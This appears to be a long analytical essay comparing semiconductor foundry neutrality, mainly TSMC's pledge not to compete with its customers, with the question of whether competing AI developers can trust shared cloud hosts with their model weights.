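# Semiconductor foundry neutrality as a model for trustworthy AI hosting

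## What chip foundries and AI hosts hold for their customers

A semiconductor foundry is a factory that makes chips designed by other companies. The largest is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), and many of its customers compete with one another. Nvidia and AMD sell AI processors, Apple and Qualcomm design phone chips, and all four send TSMC their designs months before the products go on sale. A rival would pay a great deal to see those designs. TSMC has kept such customers for nearly four decades, partly by promising never to sell chips of its own.

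AI developers now depend on their suppliers in a similar way. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make ChatGPT and Claude, train and run their models mostly on computers that belong to other companies. The company that owns or operates such computers is the host, and the developer that rents them is the tenant. Several of the biggest hosts also build models that compete with their tenants'.

### From design to wafer

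The foundry first gives the customer a process design kit, a package of rules and transistor models that describes what the foundry's production line can make, including how narrow a wire may be, how close two wires may run, and how fast a transistor switches. The customer's engineers then describe what the chip should do in a language that looks much like program code. Design software turns that description into a network of logic gates and works out where each gate sits and how the wires run between them. The customer normally does this work on computers it controls. At this stage, the foundry knows little beyond which production process the customer has picked, roughly how many chips it wants, and when it wants them.

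The result is the layout file, which describes the chip's geometry as billions of shapes sorted by layer. Engineers call the handover to the foundry "tape-out". The file contains every transistor and wire, but not the code the engineers started from, their notes, or the software that will run on the chip. An expert with enough time can work out the circuits from the shapes.

The foundry checks the customer's design file against its rules and then alters the shapes slightly, because light blurs at this scale and a square corner would come out round. It writes the altered pattern onto masks, plates that work rather like photographic negatives. Each patterned layer needs at least one mask, and an advanced chip needs dozens. The foundry keeps the masks for as long as it makes the chip.

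In production, machines then project the masks one after another onto a wafer, a disc of silicon with a light-sensitive coating. Between exposures, other machines etch material away or add it where the pattern allows. An advanced wafer spends around three months on the line. In that time the foundry learns things that aren't in the design files, such as how many wafers the customer has ordered, what share of the chips work, and how soon the customer needs them. A competitor could use this information to plan its own prices or launch date, even without understanding the chip's design.

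Some foundries also package the finished chips. In its annual report for 2025, TSMC describes a service that joins several processors and stacks of fast memory in one package, a common way to build AI chips. A foundry that does this work also sees how the customer's chip connects to parts from other suppliers.

### Companies that design, companies that manufacture, and companies that do both

An integrated device manufacturer, such as Intel, Samsung or Texas Instruments, designs chips and makes them in its own factories. A fabless company, such as Nvidia, AMD or Qualcomm, designs and sells chips but owns no factory, or "fab". A pure-play foundry, such as TSMC, GlobalFoundries or UMC, makes chips for its customers and sells none of its own. Integrated manufacturers can also make chips for other companies. Samsung runs the world's second-largest foundry business, and a phone-chip designer that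 uses it sends its layout file to a company with its own phone chips.

Before 1987, a chip designer without a factory had to buy spare capacity from manufacturers with idle production lines. Manufacturers sold this capacity because a fab is so expensive to build and run that it loses money unless it stays nearly full. MOSIS, an American service, used such capacity to make small batches of chips for students, university researchers and startup engineers.

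Outside customers got their chips made on poor terms. Manufacturers put their own products first, and customers who filled gaps in the schedule could expect little support. Many manufacturers also required customers to use their design tools, which made it hard to move the work to another factory. Manufacturers also saw their customers' designs, and often sold chips in the same market.

Morris Chang founded TSMC in 1987, after 25 years at Texas Instruments, as a spin-off from the Taiwanese government's Industrial Technology Research Institute. Carver Mead, an American engineer, had already argued for separating chip design from manufacturing, but the idea looked too costly to pursue in the United States. TSMC would make chips only for other companies, so it had no products of its own to favor over theirs. Customers could use the industry's standard design software and keep control of their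 designs until they sent them for manufacturing, a step called tape-out.

TSMC reports that it manufactured 12,682 different products for 534 customers in 2025. Its revenue in the last quarter of 2023 was about $19.7 billion, compared with $3.6 billion for Samsung's foundry business and less than $2 billion for any other foundry. Its lead is larger in the most advanced chips, where its share is usually estimated at around 90 percent. Chip designers who want the best process therefore have few alternatives, and some of TSMC's customers might stay even if they trusted it less.

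### What sits on a rented machine

An AI developer's most valuable file holds the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model together with the code to run them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the American research organization RAND, puts the weights ahead of everything else a developer owns because reproducing them takes training data, algorithms and an enormous amount of computing, while a thief needs only the model's architecture and enough computing to run it. The architecture is the plan of how the numbers fit together, and a thief might infer it from the weights themselves. The weights of a leading model already took up terabytes in 2024, which makes their theft easier to notice, but the architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize.

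A host first holds a tenant's model during training. The tenant copies its training code and data to the host's storage, and thousands of chips then adjust the model's weights over weeks or months. Hardware fails often at that scale, so the training program regularly saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, to storage in the same data center. A checkpoint from late in training is worth nearly as much as the finished model.

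After training, the tenant copies the final checkpoint to every site that will answer users. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes what happens there. When the service starts, each server loads the weights from its ordinary memory into the memory of its GPUs, the processors that do the calculations. The weights stay there, unchanged and unencrypted, and the GPUs read them at every step of every answer. One checkpoint may serve millions of requests.

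Jain and colleagues regard training as the less exposed phase, because the weights keep changing and stay on a few tightly managed clusters. Anthropic's practice only partly fits that description. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*, reported that Claude was running on a million of Amazon's own AI chips across Pennsylvania, Indiana and Mississippi. Most of the chips answered users, but Anthropic switched some to training in the evening and paused those runs when daytime demand returned, so Amazon's machines held both finished and half-trained weights on the same day.

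Anthropic also spends less on computing to serve customers than on computing for its own work. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and the outlet estimates that at least $5.93 billion of that went to training, research and internal use. Most of what Anthropic's hosts run for it is therefore work the public never sees, including experiments and models that may never be released.

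The code behind those experiments has to be on the host's machines to run, so the host could access a copy. According to a later RAND report, the know-how also exists in documents, messages and people's heads, and it can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. A host's engineer who helps a tenant fix a slow training run could learn some of it without copying anything.

Users' prompts and the model's answers pass through the same data centers. OpenAI's *Sub-processor list* (2026) covers companies that process data for its business customers. In July it included six suppliers of cloud infrastructure: Microsoft, CoreWeave, Oracle, Google, Amazon and the chipmaker Cerebras. Microsoft alone handled such data in 23 countries.

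The tenant installs its own software and decides which of its employees may log in, while the host owns the building, the servers, and the cables and switches between them. The host's technicians can open a rack, remove a disk or attach a device to the wiring. Its administrators run the management network and, where several tenants share a server, the software that keeps the tenants apart. Jain and colleagues note that a tenant can neither audit nor control the people who operate this infrastructure.

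Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) illustrates how much work access control takes even inside one company. Many teams help build a large model, so many people can get at the weights. The paper's first line of defense is to give access only to those who need it, and only for as long as they need it. This includes limits on who may enter which building or cluster and on what software may run. Google can impose both limits because it owns the machines, whereas a tenant can limit the software but has to rely on the host to control who enters the building.

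### Who hosts whom

Most of the world's AI computing capacity belongs to the hyperscalers, the very large general cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks who owns AI chips, divides their use of this capacity into renting it to customers, running their own AI labs, and powering their own products. A hyperscaler can therefore compete with the customers it rents to. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, all three sell computing power to Anthropic, resell Claude and compete with it, and Amazon and Google are also investors in the company. OpenAI's position has become similar. Microsoft's exclusive license to OpenAI's models ended in 2026, and by October, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Models Are Now On All Three Major US Cloud Platforms* (2026), Google was adding them to its cloud, the last of the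 three to do so.

Neoclouds are newer companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. CoreWeave, the largest, had 850 megawatts of data center capacity running by Epoch AI's count. There are dozens of others, including Nebius, Nscale and Lambda. A neocloud may build for a single customer. Dina (2026), in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*, reported that TensorWave will supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts over six years, at sites with no other tenants, starting in the first half of 2027. Of all the hosts, neoclouds look most like pure-play foundries. But a developer can't always tell from its contracts whose machines it is using, because Microsoft rents some capacity from neoclouds and passes it on to its own customers.

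The remaining hosts are AI developers that rent computers to their rivals. The chief example is the rocket company SpaceX, which owns xAI, the developer of the Grok models. In May 2026 it agreed to give Anthropic the entire capacity of its Colossus 1 data center, with over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, while xAI continued to work from a separate site, Colossus 2, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). By October, SpaceX was also renting capacity to Google and to the developer Reflection AI, and Khaleej Times' *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026) describes these rentals as the main source of its AI income, ahead of its own models. Chip designers in the early 1980s also bought capacity from their rivals, although those manufacturers sold it as a sideline.

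It is unclear what Anthropic puts on those machines. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes in companies' published terms, has a copy of Anthropic's list of data processors from July. The list includes Google, Amazon and Microsoft as cloud suppliers for all products, but not SpaceX. Anthropic may have been keeping customer data off SpaceX's machines at that point. Such a list covers only customer data, so the model weights could still have been on those machines.

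The table shows who hosted the leading American developers in late 2026. Some of the contracts cover capacity that the hosts had not yet delivered.

| Developer | Hosts | Hosts that also build competing models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle, CoreWeave, Cerebras; TensorWave from 2027 | Microsoft, Google, Amazon | OpenAI; Dina |
| Anthropic | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX; Nscale and Lambda under contract | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX | Tom's Hardware |
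| Google DeepMind | Google, its parent, which also rents from SpaceX | SpaceX | Epoch AI; Khaleej Times |
| Meta | Mostly its own data centers; also Google and CoreWeave | Google | Epoch AI |
| xAI | SpaceX, its parent | None | Axios |

Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, outside partners will provide the land and power and run the data centers, and Anthropic will lease the computing capacity inside them. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, which summarizes a report in Fortune, says the aim is to depend less on suppliers that also compete with Anthropic, and puts the payments under a five-year lease at $125.2 billion. Another company's staff will still operate the building and have much the same physical access as before, but their employer may have less reason to misuse it.

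Chip designers once had a similar choice between building their own factories and buying from competitors. Many instead sent their designs to a single company that also held their rivals' designs. Why did they trust that company, and could competing AI developers trust one data center in the same way?

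## What neutrality means and how the argument from foundries runs

Neutrality means four promises from a supplier: not to compete with its customers, to keep their secrets, to treat them even-handedly, and not to withdraw service at its own discretion. This definition is based on what chip designers needed from TSMC. For them, even-handed treatment meant a fair share of its production, and continued service mattered once they had no factory of their own. A supplier can keep some of these promises and break others, and some are much easier for customers to check.

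### The four promises

A foundry breaks its promise not to compete when it sells a chip that buyers might choose over a customer's chip, and an AI host breaks it when it sells a rival model. Anyone can see the breach, because a product has to go on sale to compete, but they may see it late. A supplier can work on a product for years before launch, and during that time it has a reason to look at its customers' files.

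Confidentiality fails when a customer's information, such as design files, order sizes or launch dates, reaches a rival or the supplier's own product team. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said the company has a very good idea of what its customers plan to make over several years. Customers would struggle to detect a leak because copying a file leaves the original in place and the supplier keeps the access logs. A designer might grow suspicious if a rival's chip looked much like its own, but engineers working on the same problem often arrive at similar answers.

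Even-handed treatment is harder to define, because customers differ. A company that orders a million wafers will usually pay less per wafer than one that orders a thousand, and few people would call that favoritism. A workable test is whether another customer offering the same volume, price and notice would get the same terms. A host would fail this test if it kept the newest chips for its own AI lab when a tenant had offered full price for them. Each customer sees only its own contract, so only the supplier can make the comparison, unless an auditor or a court makes it disclose its records.

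The last promise is that a supplier won't stop work, or threaten to, for a reason of its own that the contract doesn't allow. It may still stop because a customer hasn't paid or a government has banned the sale. A customer who is cut off notices at once but may never learn the real reason, since a host could blame a technical fault or a safety rule. Refusal to renew a contract is an awkward case because the supplier has kept to the contract, but the customer may have nowhere else to go. Wei, borrowing a customer's line, said that changing foundries isn't like buying milk from a different 7-Eleven, and put the time needed at about five years.

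### Security and ownership are separate matters

Security protects against outsiders, such as hackers and spies. A theft and a breach of neutrality can both leave a rival holding the files, but they need different remedies. Locks, staff vetting and encrypted storage keep thieves out. They do little to stop a company from using what it holds, because that company controls access. A host with excellent security may still be a poor choice for a tenant that competes with it, and an honest small host may lose the weights to hackers. An employee who secretly sells a customer's file falls between the two, because the company meant to keep its promise but failed to guard against its own staff.

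Whether a supplier and its customers own shares in each other affects what the supplier has to gain from breaking its promises, but it doesn't determine whether the supplier treats them all fairly. TSMC has recently moved toward such ties. Asked in July 2026 whether it would invest in its customers or in their customers, Wei said that so far it didn't. On November 10 its board approved buying up to $500 million of shares in Anthropic and the same amount in OpenAI, according to CNA's *TSMC to invest up to $1 billion in Anthropic, OpenAI*. TSMC had rarely invested in customers, suppliers or other companies around it, according to Nikkei Asia, as cited in Infobae's *TSMC, el mayor fabricante de chips del mundo* (2026).

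Google designs AI chips that TSMC makes, and it sells models that compete with those of OpenAI and Anthropic. TSMC would therefore own part of two companies that compete with one of its customers. This doesn't break the promise not to compete, since TSMC still sells no chips or models of its own, and the stakes are tiny. Anthropic was seeking a valuation of up to $1.4 trillion, at which $500 million buys less than 0.04 percent of the company. TSMC earned $23.2 billion in the third quarter alone, according to The Tribune's *TSMC to invest up to USD 1 billion in Anthropic, OpenAI*, so it would be foolish to risk its main business for these shares. At the same meeting, the board set aside up to $500 million for a new company that will make strategic investments in the semiconductor industry. That decision could matter more in time, because TSMC's customers do business in that industry.

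### How TSMC shares out scarce wafers

The shortage of advanced chips in 2025 and 2026 strained foundries' promise to treat customers evenly, but there was no sign of trouble with secrecy.

Apple used to have unusually good terms. According to an older article by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, Apple apparently didn't prepay for capacity, as other customers did, and could shift its orders within the year without a charge. In return, Apple was the first customer on each major new process, and its orders helped fill the new production lines.

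Then demand for AI chips took off. In August 2025, Wei visited Apple's headquarters to announce the largest price rise in years, according to Culpium's *Apple is Fighting for TSMC Capacity as Nvidia Takes Center Stage*, which relies partly on unnamed sources. Apple also had to compete for production capacity it could once count on. The Asia Business Daily's *Nvidia Surpasses Apple to Become TSMC's Largest Customer Amid AI Boom* reports that Nvidia's share of TSMC's revenue rose from 12 to 19 percent in 2025. TSMC's annual report gives the figure for its largest customer but doesn't name the company. When Culpium asked about the ranking, TSMC's chief financial officer said the company didn't discuss it.

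SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* calls TSMC a "kingmaker" among the customers competing for its 3-nanometer process, and finds that buyers of AI chips got clear priority over makers of consumer electronics in 2026. AI chips are larger, need more complicated packaging and sell for more. In the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei had said of the shortage that "we do not pick-and-choose or play favorites among our customers".

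Both accounts could be true. If Nvidia offers more money for a bigger order, TSMC can give it more wafers without favoring anyone. But because the prices aren't public, neither outsiders nor Apple can tell whether Nvidia got the wafers by bidding more or by being favored.

TSMC has also charged less than it probably could. Makers of memory chips raised their prices fivefold in about a year, according to Sims in *TSMC plans up to 10% price increases on advanced and mature nodes*. Wei told analysts in July that his customers couldn't survive increases of that size, and called TSMC "very trustable". This restraint helps customers, but it also gives TSMC more to decide, because when a price is too low to balance supply and demand, the seller has to choose which buyers go without wafers. Mint reported that at a groundbreaking in Arizona, Wei joked that he had no more wafers to share, and Lisa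 Su, the head of AMD, asked him for more during her own turn on stage.

TSMC's prices will still rise in 2027. MacRumors' *Apple Chipmaker TSMC Plans Price Hikes of Up to 10% in 2027* (2026), relaying Nikkei Asia, reports a basic increase of 5 to 10 percent, plus a further 10 to 15 percent for customers that order more high-performance chips than they originally forecast. A surcharge on every such order is a rule, which is easier to defend than a private decision about each customer, but it could also reward companies that forecast too much at the start.

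Wei is alert to inflated forecasts. He said in July that he believed what each customer told him about demand, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". So TSMC talks to the cloud companies that will buy its customers' chips and checks progress on their data centers before deciding how much capacity to build. TSMC can do this without revealing anything to a customer's rivals. But it still judges each customer's plans partly by what it knows about the others, so even perfect secrecy leaves it with a great deal of power over its customers.

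A supplier could keep all four promises and still build too little capacity. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* traces the shortage to TSMC's own caution. The company's spending on factories and equipment fell in 2023 and 2024, just as AI companies began to want many more chips, and a new factory takes two to three years to build. All of TSMC's customers suffered from that choice, even if TSMC divided the available chips fairly among them.

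### Who has already compared AI companies to foundries

Two businesses with a commercial interest in the comparison have published their own versions of it. *Towards Dedicated Model Foundries*, written by Fox and Barabander for the investment firm Variant, ends by inviting people with similar ideas to get in touch. It starts with companies that have valuable data and expert staff but can't afford to train a leading model. These companies hesitate to share their data with an AI developer that may later sell a competing product. The coding tool Cursor, for example, ended up competing with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

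A "dedicated model foundry" would adapt a general model to a customer's data and license the result to that customer alone. It would keep the general model and its training methods, and stay out of its customers' markets. Fox and Barabander say that Applied Compute, Thinking Machines and Prime Intellect already adapt openly available models in this way.

The proposal borrows TSMC's promises not to compete with customers and to keep their secrets, but it gives the foundry a much larger role than a host has, since the foundry also trains the model. One weakness is that a successful foundry could be strongly tempted to start selling its own products. Fox and Barabander suggest that model foundries might one day be better placed than today's leading developers to build the next generation of general models, and a foundry that did so would have both its customers' data and a powerful model of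 its own.

Hydra Host's *The Cloud's TSMC Moment* (2025) is about cost. It argues that chip designers gave up their factories because the price of a leading factory doubled about every four years, and that the cost of AI data centers is rising in a similar way. Over roughly five years, the price of a top Nvidia GPU rose from $20,000 to nearly $40,000, and its power use rose from 250 to 1,000 watts. Hydra Host expects cloud companies to give up their hardware, sell only software, and rent machines from specialist operators. It sells design, purchasing and financing services to such operators.

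That argument does not involve secrecy. The arrangement could make secrets harder to keep, because an AI developer that rented from a software-only cloud company would have to trust both that company and the operator of the machines.

### The argument in four premises

For an AI developer deciding whether to put its weights on the same host as its rivals, the argument from foundries depends on four premises:

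1. TSMC's safeguards, and not only its technical lead, explain why its customers trust it.
2. Model weights are enough like chip designs for the same safeguards to work.
3. AI hosts could adopt the safeguards and would gain by it.
4. Where the safeguards fall short, hardware or law can fill the gap.

If all four hold, competing AI developers could trust one host about as much as competing chip designers trust TSMC. The argument may also work for some promises and fail for others. For instance, a difference between model weights and chip designs could defeat the argument for confidentiality without affecting the argument about how a host allocates its chips.

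Customers may have stayed with TSMC because nobody else makes chips as well, which would weaken the first premise. Stratechery points out that the chip is a small part of the cost of a finished system, while a failed chip or a late launch can be a catastrophe, so a designer has little reason to try a cheaper or less experienced manufacturer. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, reports that people in the supply chain heard TSMC assert its bargaining power more openly in October. Wei lists customer trust, technology and manufacturing as the foundations of the business, but he has an obvious interest in saying so. And when he called TSMC "trustable", he was talking about prices, not secrets. Better evidence would come from customers that could choose between foundries of similar quality.

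As for the second premise, stolen weights are easier to use than a stolen layout file, which is worth little without a factory that can make the chip. Safeguards that are adequate for chip designs might therefore be much too weak for weights, even if a host copied them all.

TSMC had a good reason to make its promises in 1987. Hydra Host notes that the big chip companies had their own factories, so TSMC had few obvious customers and needed to attract new ones. AI hosts have much less need to attract customers, which is the main difficulty with the third premise. Amazon, Microsoft and Google told investors in late 2025 that demand for their AI computing exceeded supply. They can fill their data centers without promising anything new, and a promise not to compete would require them to give up their own models. A neocloud with no models could make that promise without giving anything up, but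 it too has little need to offer more while computing is scarce.

The fourth premise may require more than either remedy can deliver. Hardware that keeps weights encrypted could stop a host from reading them, but the host could still switch the machines off or give its next delivery of chips to another tenant. The law can govern those decisions, though a court case may take longer than a tenant can wait. A court can punish a host for secretly copying weights only if somebody discovers the copy.

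## Staying out of the customers' business

TSMC's central pledge, stated in its annual report for 2025, is "not to design, manufacture or market any semiconductor products under its own name". TSMC says that it therefore never competes with its customers. In the report's opening letter to shareholders, Wei attributes the company's success to "steadfast adherence" to this model. The pledge is a business policy that TSMC could drop, but customers have believed it for nearly forty years, partly because they would notice a breach.

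### A promise that customers can check

If TSMC developed a chip to compete with its customers, they would probably find out years before it went on sale, whereas a leak can stay hidden. A leading processor takes hundreds of engineers roughly three or four years to design. TSMC's engineers can manufacture almost any chip, but the company would also need people to decide what a processor should do and others to write the software that makes it usable. AMD has spent years trying to match the software that comes with Nvidia's AI processors. TSMC would also need a sales force to approach server makers and cloud companies, which already buy from its customers. Hiring on that scale is hard to hide in an industry where engineers move between the same few dozen firms.

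Buying a chip designer would be a quicker way for TSMC to enter its customers' business. TSMC made a net profit of $55.2 billion in 2025, so it could afford most chip designers. But it would have to announce the purchase, and competition authorities in several countries would review it.

TSMC has had reason to want products of its own, which could fill its fabs when orders are short. According to its *Form 20-F* for 2020, an annual filing with the US stock market regulator, shipments fell from 92 percent of capacity in 2016 to 81 percent in 2019. TSMC did not start selling chips of its own to use the spare capacity, and by 2020 customers' orders had raised shipments to 94 percent of capacity.

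Early warning helps only a customer that can act on it. Wei estimates that changing foundries takes about five years, which is longer than TSMC might need to release a chip of its own. A customer that saw the first signs could stop sending new designs and start working with another manufacturer, but the years before the switch was complete would be difficult.

TSMC's pledge not to compete with its customers also makes its promise of secrecy easier to believe, because it has no product team that could use a stolen design. TSMC could still pass one customer's secrets to another in return for a bigger order, or an employee could sell them.

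### Where the pledge is harder to apply

The words "under its own name" matter because TSMC does design circuits. It has design-technology subsidiaries in Canada and Japan, and its engineers design small logic circuits and memory blocks suited to its production lines. Customers use these as ready-made parts instead of each designing their own, and a large chip can contain many millions of the logic circuits. This work gives TSMC some of the skills a chip business needs, but designing these parts is still far from designing a finished processor, and TSMC doesn't sell them as chips.

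Global Unichip (GUC), a Taiwanese company, is a more awkward case. TSMC became its largest shareholder in 2003 and owns about 35 percent. GUC works for companies that want a custom chip but lack the engineers to finish one. The customer brings a specification or a partial design, and GUC turns it into a layout file, orders the wafers from TSMC and delivers the finished chips. The chips belong to the customer's product line, so neither TSMC nor GUC breaks the pledge as TSMC words it.

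But GUC competes for this work with Broadcom, Marvell and MediaTek, which are all TSMC customers. When GUC wins a contract that Broadcom wanted, TSMC gains from its own customer's loss. The gain is small, because GUC's revenue is around one percent of TSMC's, and TSMC would probably have made the chip whichever company designed it. Broadcom has more reason to care whether GUC gets earlier access to a new process or priority for wafers in a shortage. Those are questions of equal treatment, which this pledge doesn't cover.

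The pledge also protects only customers. TSMC now counts packaging, testing and mask-making as part of its market, although other companies specialize in each of them. TSMC can take business from a packaging company without breaking the pledge.

In 2026, Elon Musk's plans for a chip factory raised a question that the pledge doesn't cover. Terafab is a joint venture of Tesla and SpaceX, both of which he runs, and he wants it to supply them with chips from a site in Texas. The first phase would cost $16.8 billion. According to Chen (2026), in *TSMC breaks silence on Musk's Terafab*, TSMC confirmed in October that it was discussing manufacturing cooperation with the project, and treated control of the factory as non-negotiable.

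Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms discussions with TSMC about Terafab chipmaking collaboration*, which draws on the newsletter Culpium, describes two possible arrangements and treats both as speculation. In the first, TSMC would own and run the factory, and Musk's companies would invest in it, guarantee to buy a certain volume of chips, or both. TSMC already has joint ventures of this kind in Japan and Germany. In the second, which would be new for TSMC, SpaceX would hold the majority, and TSMC would supply the production process and run the machines.

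Neither arrangement would break the pledge, since the chips would still be Musk's. The second would put TSMC's engineers in a factory that belonged to one customer, at a time when TSMC's other customers can't get enough wafers. Some of those customers, including Google, also compete with Musk's AI business, xAI.

TSMC's insistence on running the factory probably protects TSMC more than its customers. Its production methods are its most valuable secret, and Musk's staff would learn them by operating the machines. Terafab is also working with Intel to adopt Intel's processes, according to a Jiji Press report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk’s Terafab targets 1 million wafers a month after 2032*. TSMC and Musk still disagreed publicly in November, when Musk said his own companies would build and operate the site. Meanwhile, TSMC has applied for tax relief on a possible campus of its own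 one county away, where it could serve Musk as it would any other customer.

### Two manufacturers that gave up their own chips

United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC) began in 1980 as a spin-off from the same Taiwanese research institute as TSMC. For its first fifteen years, it designed and sold its own chips and also made chips for other companies.

In 1995, UMC set out to become a pure-play foundry. It invited North American chip designers to invest in new factories in return for a share of the output, and over the next two years it turned its design departments into separate companies. They included Novatek, which designs display chips, and MediaTek, which is now one of the world's largest designers of phone chips. UMC kept shares in some of these companies at first, so the separation wasn't complete on the day they left. It was a real sacrifice all the same, since MediaTek's revenue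 is now more than twice UMC's. UMC's managers evidently thought that the conflict of interest was costing them a great deal of business. (A cloud company that gave up its AI models to reassure its tenants would face a much larger sacrifice.)

The conversion worked for a while. By 2000, UMC was the second-largest foundry, with technology close to TSMC's. It then had trouble with the 130-nanometer generation of chips, and TSMC pulled ahead. In 2018, UMC stopped developing the most advanced processes because they cost too much. MediaTek, which was once part of UMC, now has TSMC make its best phone processors.

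GlobalFoundries had a similar history. AMD had always made its own processors, but in 2009 it put its factories into a new company, funded mostly by an investment arm of the Abu Dhabi government. AMD sold its last shares in 2012. From then on, GlobalFoundries sold no chips of its own and had no owner that did, although a supply contract still committed AMD to buy wafers from it.

GlobalFoundries struggled to keep up with newer manufacturing processes. It licensed Samsung's 14-nanometer process in 2014 because its own wasn't ready, and in August 2018 it stopped work on the 7-nanometer generation. AMD announced the same day that TSMC would make its 7-nanometer products. AMD had owned GlobalFoundries' original factories less than ten years earlier, but it moved its most important work to Taiwan because GlobalFoundries could no longer do it.

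GlobalFoundries and UMC still have large businesses in older kinds of chips. In its annual report for 2025, Intel describes them as focused primarily on mature processes, and counts only TSMC, Samsung and itself as investing in the 2-nanometer generation. GlobalFoundries has also become a less clear example of a pure-play foundry, because in 2025 it bought MIPS, which licenses processor designs.

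### Two manufacturers that kept theirs

Samsung made the main processor of the first iPhone in 2007. Three years later it launched its Galaxy S phones, which competed directly with the iPhone, and in April 2011 Apple sued Samsung for copying the iPhone's design and features. Apple's complaint was about things anyone could see by picking up a Galaxy phone. Apple didn't accuse Samsung's factories of leaking its processor designs.

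Apple still bought its processors from Samsung for more than two years after filing the suit. It first moved to TSMC in 2014, with the iPhone 6, after TSMC had built a lot of new capacity for it. In 2015, when Samsung had a competitive new process, Apple split the next processor between the two manufacturers, so two iPhones of the same model could have chips from different factories. Many accounts leave out this split and treat the 2014 move as a consequence of Samsung competing with its customer. TSMC has made all of the iPhone's main processors since 2016, when it also offered a new kind of packaging that made the chip thinner.

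Apple went back a year after leaving, so distrust is unlikely to have been its main reason for leaving. It may well have wanted to depend less on a rival, and the lawsuits can't have helped the relationship. But the record fits at least as well with Apple wanting two suppliers and then settling on the better one.

Qualcomm's case is easier to interpret. Qualcomm and Samsung both sell phone processors, yet Qualcomm had Samsung make several of its best ones between 2016 and early 2022. Then in 2022 Qualcomm moved a processor from Samsung to TSMC partway through the product's life, with few design changes, and advertised power savings of up to 30 percent. Samsung was as much of a competitor in 2022 as in 2016, but the quality of its manufacturing relative to TSMC's had changed.

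Intel has had a harder time finding outside customers. It first tried in about 2010, when its factories were the best in the world. In 2012 it began selling chips with a new three-dimensional transistor, about three years before TSMC produced a similar one in volume. Intel signed several small companies and a few large ones, including Altera, Panasonic and LG Electronics. Altera suffered long delays, and Intel bought it in 2015. Despite Intel's technical lead, the large designers that competed with it stayed away. Fear of Intel was only one of several possible reasons, since Intel's design tools suited only its own engineers and it had little wish to help its competitors.

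Intel's second attempt at a foundry business began in 2021. In September 2024, Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, told employees that the foundry would become a subsidiary inside the company, to give customers "clearer separation and independence from the rest of Intel" (Gelsinger, 2024, *Pat Gelsinger on Foundry Momentum, Progress on Plan*). Intel had already begun to report the foundry's finances separately. The subsidiary would have an operating board with some independent directors, but its managers would still report to Gelsinger. The plan offered customers better information barriers but not structural separation, because the same shareholders would own both businesses and would gain if Intel's processors outsold AMD's.

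A full split has since become harder. The US government took a 10 percent stake in Intel in August 2025, along with the right to buy more shares at a low price if Intel gives up majority ownership of the foundry. A split would need approval from the other shareholders, whose stakes those purchases would dilute.

Intel acknowledges in its annual report that many of its foundry's largest potential customers sell products that compete with its own, and that it has to overcome their concerns about confidential information, intellectual property and access to capacity. At the time of the report, the foundry did nearly all of its work for Intel itself and hadn't won a significant outside customer for any of its processes. Intel warned that if this continued, it might stop developing its most advanced processes. It would then have to send its future processors to other foundries, chiefly TSMC, which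 already makes parts of some Intel processors.

Then, in November 2026, Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, announced the first outside customer for 18A, the company's newest production process. Intel hasn't named the customer. The Japanese chip designer Socionext had said in August that it would use the improved version of 18A, and Intel didn't explain how the new deal differed (Stan, 2026, *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer*). By December, other customers were considering buying shares in Intel or paying in advance to secure capacity, according to Shilov (2026), in *Intel Foundry customers mulling equity investments, CFO reveals*.

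The shortage of capacity at TSMC is a simpler explanation for Intel landing its first 18A customer than increased trust in Intel among chip designers. The analyst Ben Bajarin says in Mint's *Intel lands first 18A chip customer, takes on TSMC* that Amazon, Microsoft and Google are struggling to get enough capacity at TSMC for their own processors. A designer that can't get wafers from TSMC may accept a supplier that it would otherwise avoid.

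Tan talks about trust mostly as a matter of competence. In October he said a customer had shown him 15 areas where Intel had fallen short, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Lip-Bu Tan has spoken with Lisa Su about potential collaboration*. Intel addressed each one, and the customer agreed to work with it more closely. Tan has also discussed cooperation with Lisa Su of AMD, Intel's main rival in processors, but he gave no details. If AMD ever sent Intel a layout file for one of its best processors, that would be strong evidence that a foundry can win a rival's trust while selling competing chips.

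### The pledge or the technology

A pledge not to compete with customers is not enough to keep them. GlobalFoundries had no competing products in 2018 but still lost AMD's most advanced work, and UMC lost ground to TSMC even after giving up whole businesses. The pledge is not strictly necessary either, since Apple and Qualcomm both gave Samsung valuable designs while competing with it.

Staying out of the customers' business does seem to help a foundry. Of the world's ten largest foundries, only Samsung has a large business in chips of its own. Most of the others make older kinds of chips, and designers of those chips can often choose among several foundries of similar quality. TSMC's technical lead therefore can't explain why pure-play companies dominate that part of the market too. Another possible reason, however, is that an integrated manufacturer earns more from its own successful products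 than from a customer's wafers, so it may offer less capacity to outsiders.

TSMC's early history also suggests that its pledge not to compete with customers mattered. Hundreds of companies built their businesses around TSMC even though its technology trailed Intel's for most of its first three decades. They chose to design chips without owning a factory, which would have been much riskier if their only suppliers had been competitors. They weren't passing up Intel's best factories, though, because Intel wasn't offering those on similar terms.

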